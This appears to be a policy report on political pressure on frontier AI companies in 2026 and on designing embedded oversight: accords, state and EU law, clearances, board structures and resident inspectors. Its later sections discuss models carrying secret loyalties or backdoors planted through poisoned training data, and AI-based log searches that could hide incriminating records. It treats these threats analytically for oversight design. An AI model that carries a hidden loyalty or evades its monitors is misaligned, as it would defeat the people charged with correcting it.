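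### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

American defense and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. DCSA gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million. Throughout, the company's terms prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. These facts come from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which also found that the Pentagon had recorded no supply chain concern about Anthropic before March 2, 2026.

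In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services allow "any lawful use." Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

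On February 24, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. Otherwise, he would label it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On the afternoon of the deadline, Trump called the company a "radical left, woke company" and told every federal agency to stop using its products. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defense.

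The Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk on March 3, relying on two laws that let it exclude risky suppliers. Emil Michael, the under secretary who was also negotiating the contract, justified the designation in a four-page memo. He wrote that Anthropic had become hostile and might disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation. Anthropic answered that it can't access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. It also called the designation unprecedented for an American company, according to Venable's *Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Declaration Raises Federal Contractor Concerns* (2026).

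The government later stopped relying on the claim about deployed models and argued that Anthropic might tamper with a future version. This concern is more serious because such tampering could amount to a secret loyalty, which the Pentagon's tests might miss. But any developer could do the same, and the government conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than other models. It singled out Anthropic because it no longer trusted the company, partly due to the company's statements to the press.

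### Two courts and two answers

Anthropic had to fight the designation in two courts because the two laws behind it have separate appeal routes. In California it challenged the use of section 3252 of Title 10, which covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system. Before excluding a supplier under this section, the Pentagon must consult its procurement officials, determine in writing that less intrusive measures aren't reasonably available, and notify Congress. Pentagon regulations also require a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence.

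Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on August 27, concluding that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its speech, denied it a hearing, and gone beyond what section 3252 allows. Michael had dated his memo three days after Hegseth announced the decision, and the record did not show what milder measures the Pentagon had considered. The risk assessment came from Michael, not the intelligence office. On March 4, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to an agreement. The Pentagon could still choose another supplier. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal.

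Challenges under the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, go straight to the D.C. Circuit. In April a three-judge panel refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. The judges weighed possible financial harm to one company against the prospect of courts managing how the military obtains AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

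On September 25, the panel ruled two to one for the Pentagon, with Judge Karen Henderson dissenting. Judge Gregory Katsas, who had also written the opinion in *Lee v. Garland*, found it reasonable to fear that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the Pentagon considered authorized and necessary (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, and that the Pentagon did not give it the notice and chance to respond that Congress required (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse predicted that the full court would probably grant it, citing three major cases since 2018 in which that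 court had reversed rulings that favored the executive branch (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026)).

For now, the Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and keep contractors from using it in defense work. The California ruling rejects the broader ban on contractors' other business with Anthropic, which made up most of the revenue at stake. Anthropic estimated that it would lose billions of dollars in 2026 revenue without the court's protection.

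In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) defends the Pentagon on behalf of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank. Thayer accepts that a company may criticize the government and turn down its business, but argues that the military can't depend on an essential supplier that reserves control over lawful uses of its product. This is a good argument for buying AI from another company, but a much weaker one for forbidding a contractor to use Claude for its payroll.

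The evidence that the government wanted to punish Anthropic seems strong, especially the order of events. Michael's continued negotiation is more ambiguous, because a buyer who distrusts a supplier may still hope that a better contract would solve the problem.

Anthropic also had much more public support than SentinelOne. Employees of OpenAI and Google, two of its main competitors, filed a brief in its favor, as did technology trade groups and retired military officers.

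### The letter that took Fable 5 offline

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and a more powerful related model, Mythos 5, on June 9, 2026. Three days later, the Commerce Department told the company by letter that it needed an export license before any foreign national could use either model. Anthropic disabled both for all customers within hours, presumably because it had no quick way to check every user's nationality.

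According to Anthropic, the government was worried that users could bypass Fable 5's safeguards and use it to find software flaws. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* reports that Anthropic replied that the problem was narrow and that it had not received detailed written support for the government's position. The legal basis was the Export Control Reform Act. According to Digital Applied (2026), no one is known to have used this power against a commercial AI model before, and the department had not written a regulation explaining how it would do so.

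Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 on July 1 under an agreement with the government (*Fable's Return and Fallout*). No court appears to have ruled, and three weeks would have left little time for a ruling.

The evidence of a political motive is much weaker here than in the Pentagon dispute. Fable 5 belonged to a class of models with strong hacking abilities, and an honest official might well have wanted to stop its release abroad until someone had checked the safeguards. But the same administration had been fighting the company in public for months. Without a published standard or a detailed explanation, outsiders can't tell whether the administration would have treated a friendlier company the same way.

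### Presidential control of the regulators

A regulator can resist political pressure more easily if the president can't dismiss its leaders at will. Congress therefore gave the members of many commissions fixed terms and allowed the president to remove them only for reasons such as neglect of duty.

In February 2025 Trump signed an executive order requiring these independent agencies to submit their significant regulations to the White House for review. That June he dismissed Christopher Hanson, a member of the NRC, without giving a cause. Hanson said the dismissal was contrary to law and long-standing precedent. The White House said organizations work better when their leaders work toward the same goals. Nine months later, the remaining commissioners approved the large cut in nuclear inspections.

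The NRC also followed the president quickly in the Anthropic dispute. On February 28, the day after Trump's post, it refused a request to authorize a Claude model, saying its use was "strictly prohibited." Lin later found this decision and similar ones at seven other agencies unlawful.

The Supreme Court settled most of the legal question on June 29, 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*. Trump had fired Rebecca Slaughter, a member of the Federal Trade Commission, in March 2025 because her service was "inconsistent with [the] Administration's priorities." The lower courts sided with her, relying on *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision that protected commissioners like her. The Supreme Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor* 6–3. The National Law Review notes that the dismissals left the commission with two of its five members, both from the president's party.

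The ruling affects dozens of agencies, and its reasoning seems to cover the NRC, which also writes rules and enforces them. But the court ruled the other way on a member of the Federal Reserve's board, according to the National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*. Of the overseers discussed so far, the Federal Reserve's bank examiners therefore seem to have the best legal protection from the White House.

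### The case for elected control

Supporters of the ruling see presidential control as a safeguard in its own right. Smith (2026), in *Trump v. Slaughter*, welcomes it because the Constitution gives the power to remove executive officials to "any president", whatever party they belong to. If a commissioner ignores the policies people voted for, they can vote out the president but not the commissioner. Elected control may also reduce capture, since a new president can replace commissioners who have grown too close to the industry. If an AI regulator allowed a catastrophe, a president who could neither choose nor remove its leaders could fairly deny responsibility.

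This argument is convincing for general policy, such as how strict safety rules should be, but weaker for decisions about a particular company. Voters choose a president every four years on many issues at once, and they may never learn that an official privately pressured a company. Members of Congress are elected too, and they wrote the limits on removal that the Supreme Court has now struck down. Huntington's distinction between objective and subjective control helps here, because a regulator can carry out an elected government's policies without being used against its critics.

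### Which protections held

The disputes give a rough idea of how well different protections work against politicization.

- Court review has protected companies best. Four law firms and Anthropic all won in the trial courts, and an early injunction kept Anthropic's federal business largely intact while its California case continued. Judges have been much less willing to interfere with clearances and military purchasing, and a suspension that lasts three weeks may end before they can rule.
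- Published criteria help when they are narrow. Lin could compare Anthropic's conduct with a statute about sabotage by adversaries and find that it didn't fit. But the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation on much the same facts, so a company's protection can depend on which law the government chooses.
- Written reasons make a false explanation easier to expose. The dates on the Pentagon's documents did much of the damage to its case in California. SentinelOne and the users of Fable 5 had far less to examine.
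- A chance to reply before the decision can correct honest mistakes as well as discourage abuse. In August 2026 the D.C. Circuit sent back the Pentagon's designation of a Chinese company, Hesai, because of procedural errors. The D.C. Circuit (2026) noted that the law behind the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies doesn't expressly require notice or a chance to respond. Anthropic, an American company, lost a month later although it too complained that it had received no notice.
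- Fixed terms no longer protect most commissioners, because the president can dismiss them at will. They may still protect the Federal Reserve's board, and the directors of a private body whose members the president doesn't appoint.
- Divided authority worked poorly when all the officials answered to the same president. The requirement that the Pentagon's intelligence office assess the risk should have produced a second opinion on Anthropic, but Hegseth accepted the negotiator's memo instead. Congress was supposed to be the outside check. Its committees received Hegseth's letters about the designation, which didn't describe any milder measures he had considered, and they didn't ask for more information.

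## Which parts could be applied to frontier AI developers

AI companies already have some of what embedded oversight would need. Six of them have promised the White House that they would have internal safety teams, outside auditors and board committees. The European Union and two American states impose legal duties on AI companies, and at least one company holds a facility security clearance. But no government appears to have a permanent inspector inside any of them.

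### The White House accord and its deadlines

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control.

- Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. They cover risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and should stop models from hacking into systems.
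- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems they reveal.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
- An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors, and makes sure that the company acts on them.

Large listed companies organize their financial controls similarly, so executives and directors will find the design familiar. But the auditor's findings go to the board committee, and the four layers include no channel for reporting them to Congress or a regulator.

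The accord had no dates until December 3, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. They agreed to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a plan for technical controls by December 31. Minimum standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027. The board committee's deadline is the least firm, since the companies "will aim to" have it meet by the end of January, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

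A company that misses these dates faces no legal penalty. Semafor, as quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), calls the accord "nonbinding", and Mascellino reports that it creates no new regulatory requirements. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

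The administration had taken a similar approach in June with an executive order. IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity* explains that companies voluntarily give the government a first look at new models under the order. Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026) describes that policy as focused more on cybersecurity and national security than on AI safety in general.

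A company that broke its promises might still fear the president's displeasure, which badly hurt Anthropic in 2026. But a penalty that depends on the president's mood is a poor substitute for a fine set by law, since a favored company could expect to escape it. The task force is also a concern because its chair, the director of national intelligence, and one of its vice chairs, Emil Michael, serve at the president's pleasure. Michael wrote the Pentagon's memo against Anthropic.

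The accord also doesn't define who may act as an auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that two developers could keep the same promise through assessments of very different quality. A company could hire the firm that designed its controls or agree to a scope that leaves out the main risks. Desai runs a business that sells such assessments and would benefit from stricter standards, but the criticism seems correct. Desai wants assessors to disclose their commercial ties, explain their methods and submit to independent quality reviews.

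The internal controls are mainly meant to catch models that do something the company doesn't want, so they could miss a secret loyalty built into a model on the chief executive's orders. The board committee would be in the best position to object, provided its members could find out about the loyalty and didn't owe their seats to that executive.

### Legal duties in Europe, California and New York

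The European Union's AI Act gives the European Commission much stronger powers than the White House has under the accord. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission can demand documents from developers of general-purpose AI models, evaluate the models itself or through independent experts, and request access to source code. It can require a company to reduce a serious risk, restrict a model's sale or withdraw the model from the European market. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

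Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Commission doesn't answer to the American president, so it would keep its powers even if the White House tried to protect a friendly company. But it works from outside the company, usually in response to a concern. The AI Act also exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, so the Commission's authority over a model that a company uses only internally is uncertain.

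California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish and follow a safety framework, and publish a report on each new frontier model. They have 15 days to tell the state about a critical safety incident, or 24 hours to alert the authorities if people are in imminent danger. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

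New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 2027 but gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident. It also creates an oversight office within the state's financial regulator. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, which is small for companies this large, so bad publicity would probably matter more.

SB 53 requires developers to explain in their frameworks how they protect unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification, including by their own people. That could catch an engineer acting alone, but it would be less useful against a chief executive, who could authorize the change. The law defines catastrophic risk by deaths, injuries and property damage from events such as a weapons attack or a model escaping control, so a bloodless seizure of power might not qualify. Its whistleblower protections mainly cover employees whose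 job is to manage safety risks, so an engineer who noticed something odd in the training code might have to rely on more general employment law.

### How the existing arrangements compare

The table applies the four questions from the beginning of this report to each earlier case and to the accord.

| Arrangement | Legal hook | Who sits inside, and who pays | Access | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
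| Facility clearance | Wish for classified work | The company's own security officers, paid by the company | Classified work and related staff records, with periodic government reviews | Loss of clearance and classified contracts |
| Proxy board | Foreign owner's wish to keep a company's clearance | Government-approved citizens, paid by the company | Board papers, security plans and records of contact with the owner | Proxy holders can outvote the owner, and the government can cancel contracts |
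| Resident inspectors | Operating license | At least two NRC employees per plant, paid by the NRC | Immediate access to the plant, its staff and its records | More inspections, fines or a shutdown order |
| Huawei centre | Written agreement | Vetted Huawei employees, paid by Huawei | Source code and binaries | Critical reports, which could lead officials to change their advice |
| Bank examiners | Charter and deposit insurance | Government employees, paid by their agency | Nearly any document, meeting or employee | Orders, fines and limits on growth |
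| White House accord | Voluntary promise | An internal team and a hired auditor, paid by the company | Whatever the company allows | None in law |

The legal basis for oversight seems to matter most. Nuclear plants and banks can't operate without the government's permission, and they are the two cases in which government employees work inside the company with broad access. When a company is only seeking a contract or a sale, it usually pays the people who oversee it from inside.

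*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the think tank RAND, reaches a similar conclusion. It compares seven American security regimes, which protect nuclear plants, chemical plants, the electric grid, classified information, other defense information, health records and payment card data. A nuclear operator must have a license, but a company can leave the classified contracting program if it finds the rules too burdensome and doesn't depend on the work.

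RAND says a regime needs a capable body to run it, clear requirements, a way to verify compliance, and enforcement. Several of its examples show what happens when one of these is weak.

The electric industry first tried voluntary standards, much as AI companies are doing now. Some utilities didn't fully comply, and the industry's own body asked Congress for help. A 2005 law gave that body the power to penalize utilities that broke the standards. The signatories of the AI accord likewise accept that turning their promises into law may eventually make sense. The electric industry's experience suggests that they shouldn't wait long, though it had the advantage that everyone notices a blackout.

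Self-certification also failed in two of the cases. Federal health officials began auditing hospitals and insurers that had been assessing themselves, and found that many lacked basic protections for electronic records. The Pentagon let contractors certify their own cybersecurity until a 2019 audit found missing safeguards such as multifactor authentication. It now requires many of them to undergo outside assessments. These organizations were mostly careless or short of money, and a company with something to hide would presumably report on itself less accurately.

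Even a good law needs staff to enforce it and regular updates. The health privacy rules apply to more than a million organizations, but the number of investigators enforcing them fell by 30% between 2010 and 2023, to as few as 60 at one point, while complaints and data breaches rose substantially. Officials went more than a decade without updating their cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants, and AI guidance would go out of date much faster. The law behind the chemical plant program then expired in 2023, which left the government unable to enforce the program.

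### RAND's four options for AI

Mitch and colleagues propose four ways to improve security at AI companies.

| Option | Expected security | Likelihood of compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards set by a new law | High | High | High |
| Standards for companies that sell AI to the government | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Certification by an industry body | Medium to low | Medium to low | Low |
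| Voluntary cooperation with the government | Low | Low | Low |

The mandatory option comes closest to embedded oversight. A new institute in the Commerce Department would audit companies and inspect them in person, and government hackers would test each company's defenses. Companies would file quarterly risk reports, whistleblowers would have legal protection, and the institute could suspend a company's operations. The White House accord falls between the last two options, since it includes an outside auditor but no certificate that a company could lose.

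These ratings are informed guesses. RAND found too little public data to determine which regimes produce the best security, and its researchers interviewed relatively few people who worked at AI companies. The researchers also focused mainly on the theft, misuse and compromise of models. A company could protect its weights perfectly against Chinese hackers and still have a chief executive who planned to misuse the weights.

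RAND's discussion of how to write the rules is relevant to both dangers. Detailed rules are easier to enforce evenly, but companies may treat them as boxes to tick. Rules that set a goal and let each company decide how to reach it suit a fast-changing technology better, but someone must then judge whether the company has done enough, which gives officials more room to favor or punish it. For AI, the rules should probably be detailed about access, record-keeping and who may change a model, and more flexible about how to test it.

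### Which AI companies hold clearances

According to court records, Anthropic has a Top Secret facility clearance. In a job advertisement, the company also mentions "Facility Security Clearances", in the plural, and classified contracts with the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies. Its Claude model was one of the few language models approved for the Pentagon's classified networks until the company's dispute with the Pentagon, according to Fortune (2026).

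OpenAI very probably has a facility clearance too, though it doesn't seem to have announced one. It has advertised for a *Personnel Security Specialist* who understands the government's manual for cleared contractors and can handle clearances and inspections, and for a *Senior Special Programs Security Manager* to run security for some of the government's most tightly restricted programs. In late February 2026 it agreed to supply models for classified use, as it explains in *Our agreement with the Department of War*.

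The Pentagon later approved eight technology companies, including Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, to provide AI on its secret and top secret networks. That approval concerns products and networks, and is not a facility clearance. SpaceX launches spy satellites, so it almost certainly has a clearance as well. Much less is publicly known about Meta.

As with other contractors, these clearances cover only classified work, and the government can't easily extend them to commercial models by classifying the model weights. The 2009 executive order on classification applies to information that the government owns or controls, or that was produced for it, and a commercial model normally meets none of these conditions.

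Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* reports that cleared OpenAI employees will work with government personnel under the deal, partly so that the company keeps control over safety. This reverses the resident inspector model, in which the government places its staff inside a company. The OpenAI employees could help prevent misuse by the government, but they wouldn't help the government detect misuse by OpenAI.

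Some parts of the clearance system would still be worth copying. AI companies could vet everyone who can alter a frontier model or copy its weights, whether or not they do classified work. RAND suggests giving AI developers more access to the government's vetting programs. Each company could also name a senior official who must certify every year that its controls work. Companies could be required to tell the FBI about evidence of a plot, as cleared contractors must.

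A separate vetting law with published criteria and a right of appeal would be safer than applying the clearance rules to AI companies. Clearances are generally limited to US citizens, and many AI researchers are foreign nationals, so the same limit would exclude much of the workforce, including people who might have blown the whistle. The president could also use a clearance system to remove employees he disliked, as the order against Chris Krebs and his colleagues shows, and courts might refuse to intervene.

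### Could approved directors check a founder?

The government's power to require a proxy board depends on foreign ownership. At most leading AI companies, the people with the most control are American founders, whom these rules don't cover.

*Anthropic IPO Live* (Wise, 2026) reports that chief executive Dario Amodei and six other people have 50.1% of the voting power in Anthropic through a company that owns a single special share. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the filing creates five classes of common stock, only one of which is for sale. Zuckerberg has similar control over Meta, as Musk does over SpaceX, and Google's two founders together hold about half the votes in its parent company. OpenAI is different because a nonprofit foundation appoints its board.

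Anthropic has its own check, a separate trust called the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). But the founders can overrule the trust if they have the employees' support (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). A single founder who wanted to overrule it would need to persuade both the other founders and the staff. That is a real constraint, but it would be weak if they all trusted the same leader.

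Congress could require each AI company to have a few government-approved directors. They would be a minority, like the outside directors at some foreign-owned contractors, so a founder's allies could outvote them. They would be useful mainly because they could see the company's records. Delaware, where many large companies are incorporated, gives directors a broad right to inspect those records. An approved director could ask who had authorized an unusual training run and go to court if managers refused to answer.

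A founder with most of the votes could normally replace such a director, so the law would need to copy Leonardo DRS's limits on dismissal and pay cuts, and its protection against lawsuits.

Giving a founder's votes to proxy holders would be a much stronger check, because they could dismiss a chief executive who was also the main owner. It would also be far more dangerous, because the president's officials would be choosing the people who controlled a frontier AI company. That would be very useful to a president planning to stay in power illegally. The founder would probably also sue for compensation. A foreign company accepts a proxy board as a condition of owning an American defense business, but a domestic founder would be losing control of a company he had built.

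Minority directors are therefore the better option, and the government shouldn't choose them alone. For example, the company's independent directors could propose candidates, and a panel drawn from both parties could reject unsuitable ones.

The board committees promised in the accord could adopt more features of proxy boards without the government appointing anyone. At Leonardo DRS, the committee chair can veto the security officer's removal. An AI company could similarly let its committee veto the dismissal of the head of its internal safety team and the choice of auditor. The chief executive and general counsel sit on the committee at Leonardo DRS, but their counterparts at an AI company should stay off its committee.

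### Making paid insiders more independent

The accord's internal teams and auditors will be on the company's payroll, as the Huawei inspectors were. The inspectors still gave Britain frank reports, and Britain's methods would be fairly easy to copy.

The most useful rule to copy is probably that the government received findings at the same time as Huawei, though published reports and yearly checks on the inspectors' independence would also be worth copying. Suppose an AI company's auditor discovered that someone had deleted the records of a training run. If only the company received the report at first, managers could argue over the wording for weeks. If the auditor had to send it to the board committee and an outside regulator on the same day, managers could still dispute it but couldn't hide it. The regulator would need to keep trade secrets and dangerous technical details confidential.

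GCHQ helped choose the staff who inspected Huawei's equipment in Britain, but an intelligence agency shouldn't choose the staff of an AI developer's auditor. Huawei's inspectors were looking for sabotage by a foreign government, so British officials had good reason to want honest work. American officials might prefer an auditor who overlooked an AI model's secret loyalty to the president.

Some companies may go further voluntarily. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as a sign that the company will accept "embedded evaluators" unilaterally but wants the rest of a plan called "Pacing the Frontier" to apply to the whole industry. This could be a valuable experiment, but a company that invites evaluators in can also ask them to leave, and the companies that most need them are probably the least likely to invite them.

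### Inspectors and the Fourth Amendment

The United States would need a new law to station government inspectors at an unwilling AI company. That law would have to satisfy the Fourth Amendment, which prohibits unreasonable searches of businesses as well as homes. Three Supreme Court decisions are particularly relevant.

In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the owner of an electrical and plumbing business in Idaho refused to let a workplace safety inspector into the working area. A federal law allowed such inspections without a warrant, but the court ruled for the owner and rejected the idea that a company agrees to searches merely by doing business. The warrant it required is easier to get than one in a criminal case, because an agency doesn't need evidence of a violation and can instead show that it chose the business under a neutral inspection plan.

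The court recognizes an exception for "closely regulated" industries, whose owners can't expect much privacy from inspectors. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), it upheld a warrantless police search of a Brooklyn junkyard that had turned up stolen vehicles, and set three conditions for such searches. The government must have a substantial interest in regulating the business, warrantless inspections must be necessary, and the law must limit when, where and how inspectors search so that it can take the place of a warrant.

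*Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) made the exception look narrower. Los Angeles required hotels to show their guest records to any police officer who asked, and an owner who refused could go to jail. The court struck this down 5–4 because owners had no chance to have a neutral decision-maker review the demand before they faced punishment. It noted that it had recognized only liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and junkyards as closely regulated industries.

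AI companies would have a good argument that they don't belong on that list, because they have no long history of close regulation. The government would answer that the list isn't closed and that frontier AI is at least as dangerous as junkyards, which are on it. The government might win, especially after a serious accident, but Congress shouldn't write a law that depends on that outcome.

A license would be a stronger basis, as it is for nuclear plants and in Wills's proposal. An AI company could still argue in court that the government may not make it give up a constitutional right in exchange for permission to do business. The law would be easier to defend if it limited inspectors to specified places, systems and purposes, and gave companies a quick way to challenge unusual demands.

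Congress could let inspectors work in the offices and read the logs of training runs at any time, but require them to issue a formal demand for executives' private messages. The company could ask a judge to review that demand before handing anything over. To prevent tampering in the meantime, inspectors could have a right to preserve the relevant records immediately and read them only after the judge had ruled. The court in *Patel* similarly said officers could guard a hotel's records until a hearing.

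These limits would slow an honest inspector, but they would also protect a company if the White House sent an inspector to search for embarrassing messages. Given what happened to Anthropic, that protection seems worth some delay.

Contracts would be quicker than a law because the government can make inspectors' access a condition of buying a company's AI. They would bind only companies that wanted them, and the Pentagon could use the terms as leverage in other disputes. They might be a good way to test inspection methods while Congress debated a law.

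### How many inspectors would it take?

If each of the accord's six signatories had a team of 20, the size of the Federal Reserve's largest dedicated bank teams, the government would need 120 supervisors. The NRC had about 150 resident inspectors in 2022, so 120 would be a normal size for a program of this kind. Adding Microsoft and Amazon, which didn't sign the accord, would raise the total to 160. Managers and shared specialists would add somewhat more.

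Even 20 people could review little of the activity at an AI company. If each read 100 transcripts a week and did nothing else, together they would cover only 2% of those that Anthropic's monitors flag. They would have to use software to search the rest and spend most of their time on matters such as who had permission to change a model.

That software would probably use AI too. A supervisor who used Anthropic's model to search Anthropic's logs would be trusting the company under examination, because a model secretly loyal to Anthropic could leave out incriminating logs. Using models from several competing companies would reduce this risk, but it would also give one company's model access to another's confidential logs, so the supervisors would need to run the models on computers they controlled.

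Pay is a bigger problem than headcount. Most federal salaries top out near $200,000, about a fifth of what Thomas thinks a good AI engineer costs, though bank regulators have higher pay scales of their own. But supervisory teams would also need investigators, auditors and security specialists, who cost much less. Anthropic's Facility Security Officer (FSO) job pays $220,000 to $340,000, and OpenAI's personnel security job pays $126,000 to $175,000 plus shares.

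Suppose each team had eight AI engineers paid $1 million a year and twelve other specialists paid $300,000. Pay for six teams would total about $70 million a year. Even if all 120 people were engineers, the total would be $120 million, less than 0.1% of the $131 billion that Mowshowitz says Anthropic alone has on hand. An industry levy could easily cover this, just as fees already cover much of the NRC's budget. The main obstacle is that Congress would have to let these officials earn far more than nearly all other civil servants.

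Experience would be harder to obtain. Nuclear residents need one or two years to learn a plant whose design hardly changes, and an AI company could replace its main models and training methods in that time. Supervisors who had recently worked in the industry would start with an advantage, but they might have friends at the companies they oversaw or own shares in them. Congress could require them to sell those shares and bar them from supervising a former employer. It could also let engineers serve as supervisors for two or three years, which would keep their knowledge current but give them a reason to please potential future employers.

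### The security risk that inspectors add

Every supervisor is another person a foreign spy could bribe or deceive. The risk would grow if supervisors kept their notes in one central database, because a single break-in could expose several companies.

An inspector could also take part in a power grab. If inspectors could copy a model's weights, a president could order them to do so. An inspector able to change the model could insert a secret loyalty as easily as a company engineer could. Nuclear inspectors observe reactors but never operate them, and AI inspectors should similarly be able to read code and logs but not alter them.

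Supervisors could examine the most sensitive material at the company's offices, as Bennett suggests, on machines that can't send data elsewhere. For tests on the weights themselves, a supervisor could submit a program and a company engineer could run it while both watched. The computer would record every file the supervisor opened, and the company and a second overseer would each keep a copy. These precautions would slow the work, but supervisors could still see what they need to.

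Supervisors would also need background checks, but if they relied on ordinary security clearances, the president could end an unwelcome inspection by suspending those clearances. Congress could create a separate vetting process for access to unclassified company secrets and let supervisors appeal its decisions to a judge. The president could still decide who gets access to classified projects.

Rotating supervisors between companies every few years would help prevent capture, but each supervisor would carry one developer's secrets to a rival. Bank examiners pose the same risk, although a loan book is less useful to a rival bank than a new training method is to a rival AI company. One compromise would be to rotate the head of each team on a fixed schedule and keep most of the team's engineers at one company for longer. Staff from another team could review the team's findings without getting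 full access to the code.

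## What embedded inspectors would and would not detect

Even an inspector with good access would have to recognize wrongdoing among thousands of ordinary decisions. An insider power grab might involve training a secret loyalty into a model, using a model privately without its safeguards, diverting computing power, hiding a capability from the board, removing staff who object, and copying model weights out of the company. AI companies regularly do similar things for good reasons.

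### Six acts and the traces they leave

Suppose a company has four kinds of overseer: a security officer on its own staff who watches its systems, a government-approved director on its board, resident inspectors who can read its code and logs, and an outside auditor who visits once or twice a year. The table gives rough guesses about who would notice each act and when, assuming nobody has tampered with the records.

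| Act | Main trace | Who would probably notice first | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training in a secret loyalty | Training data, changes to code, the model's behavior | Resident inspector | Weeks, or never |
| Private use of a model without safeguards | Permissions and usage logs | Security officer or resident inspector | Days, if logging works |
| Diverting computing power | Chip schedules and bills | Resident inspector for a large diversion, auditor for a small one | Days to a year |
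| Hiding a capability from the board | Differences between test results and board papers | Approved director, with a resident inspector's help | The next board meeting, or months |
| Removing staff who object | Personnel records, and the people who left | Security officer, then the approved director | Days for one departure, months for a pattern |
| Copying weights out | Large data transfers | Security officer | Minutes to days |

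Inspectors would find a secret loyalty hardest to recognize. Companies constantly adjust their models' behavior, and researchers sometimes build disloyal models to practice catching them. A resident who found such a model would need to know who approved the project and whether any product was built from it. The suspicious documents could also be a tiny part of the training data. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, cite an experiment in which 250 documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor, a hidden response to a particular trigger, in models of up to 13 billion parameters. They recommend tamper-proof logs and auditable records of where training data came from. An inspector would still have to confirm that the weights in use came from the recorded training, much as Huawei's inspectors had to match code to running programs.

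Inspectors could mistake private use of an unsafeguarded model for research, since staff need such models for safety tests. Such use can also go unrecorded by accident. Until April 2026, a setting meant for internal use turned off Anthropic's bioweapons filters for about 50,000 people who had access through its human feedback platforms, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The same setting turned off the logging of flagged exchanges, so finding them later required searching the raw transcripts. An inspector should therefore check that logging works before treating an empty log as evidence that there was no misuse.

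The use of computing power is harder to hide because chips are expensive and research teams compete for them. A resident inspector could compare the chip schedule with the list of approved projects. A large unexplained run would stand out, but a small one might pass as exploratory work. Perhaps only an auditor adding up the whole year's use would notice it.

Approved directors depend on what managers put in the board papers. A resident inspector would see the test results but might not know what the board had heard, so inspectors and directors would need a right to talk privately. Managers could say, often truthfully, that they had left out a result because it was preliminary.

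Inspectors would easily see that an employee had been dismissed, but would find it hard to tell why. The security officer cancels a departing employee's access, and a director can ask why the person left. Managers might cite poor performance, a reorganization or the automation of the job. A pattern of departures would be more informative, such as most of the people able to review training code leaving within a few months. Inspectors could also offer every departing employee a private interview.

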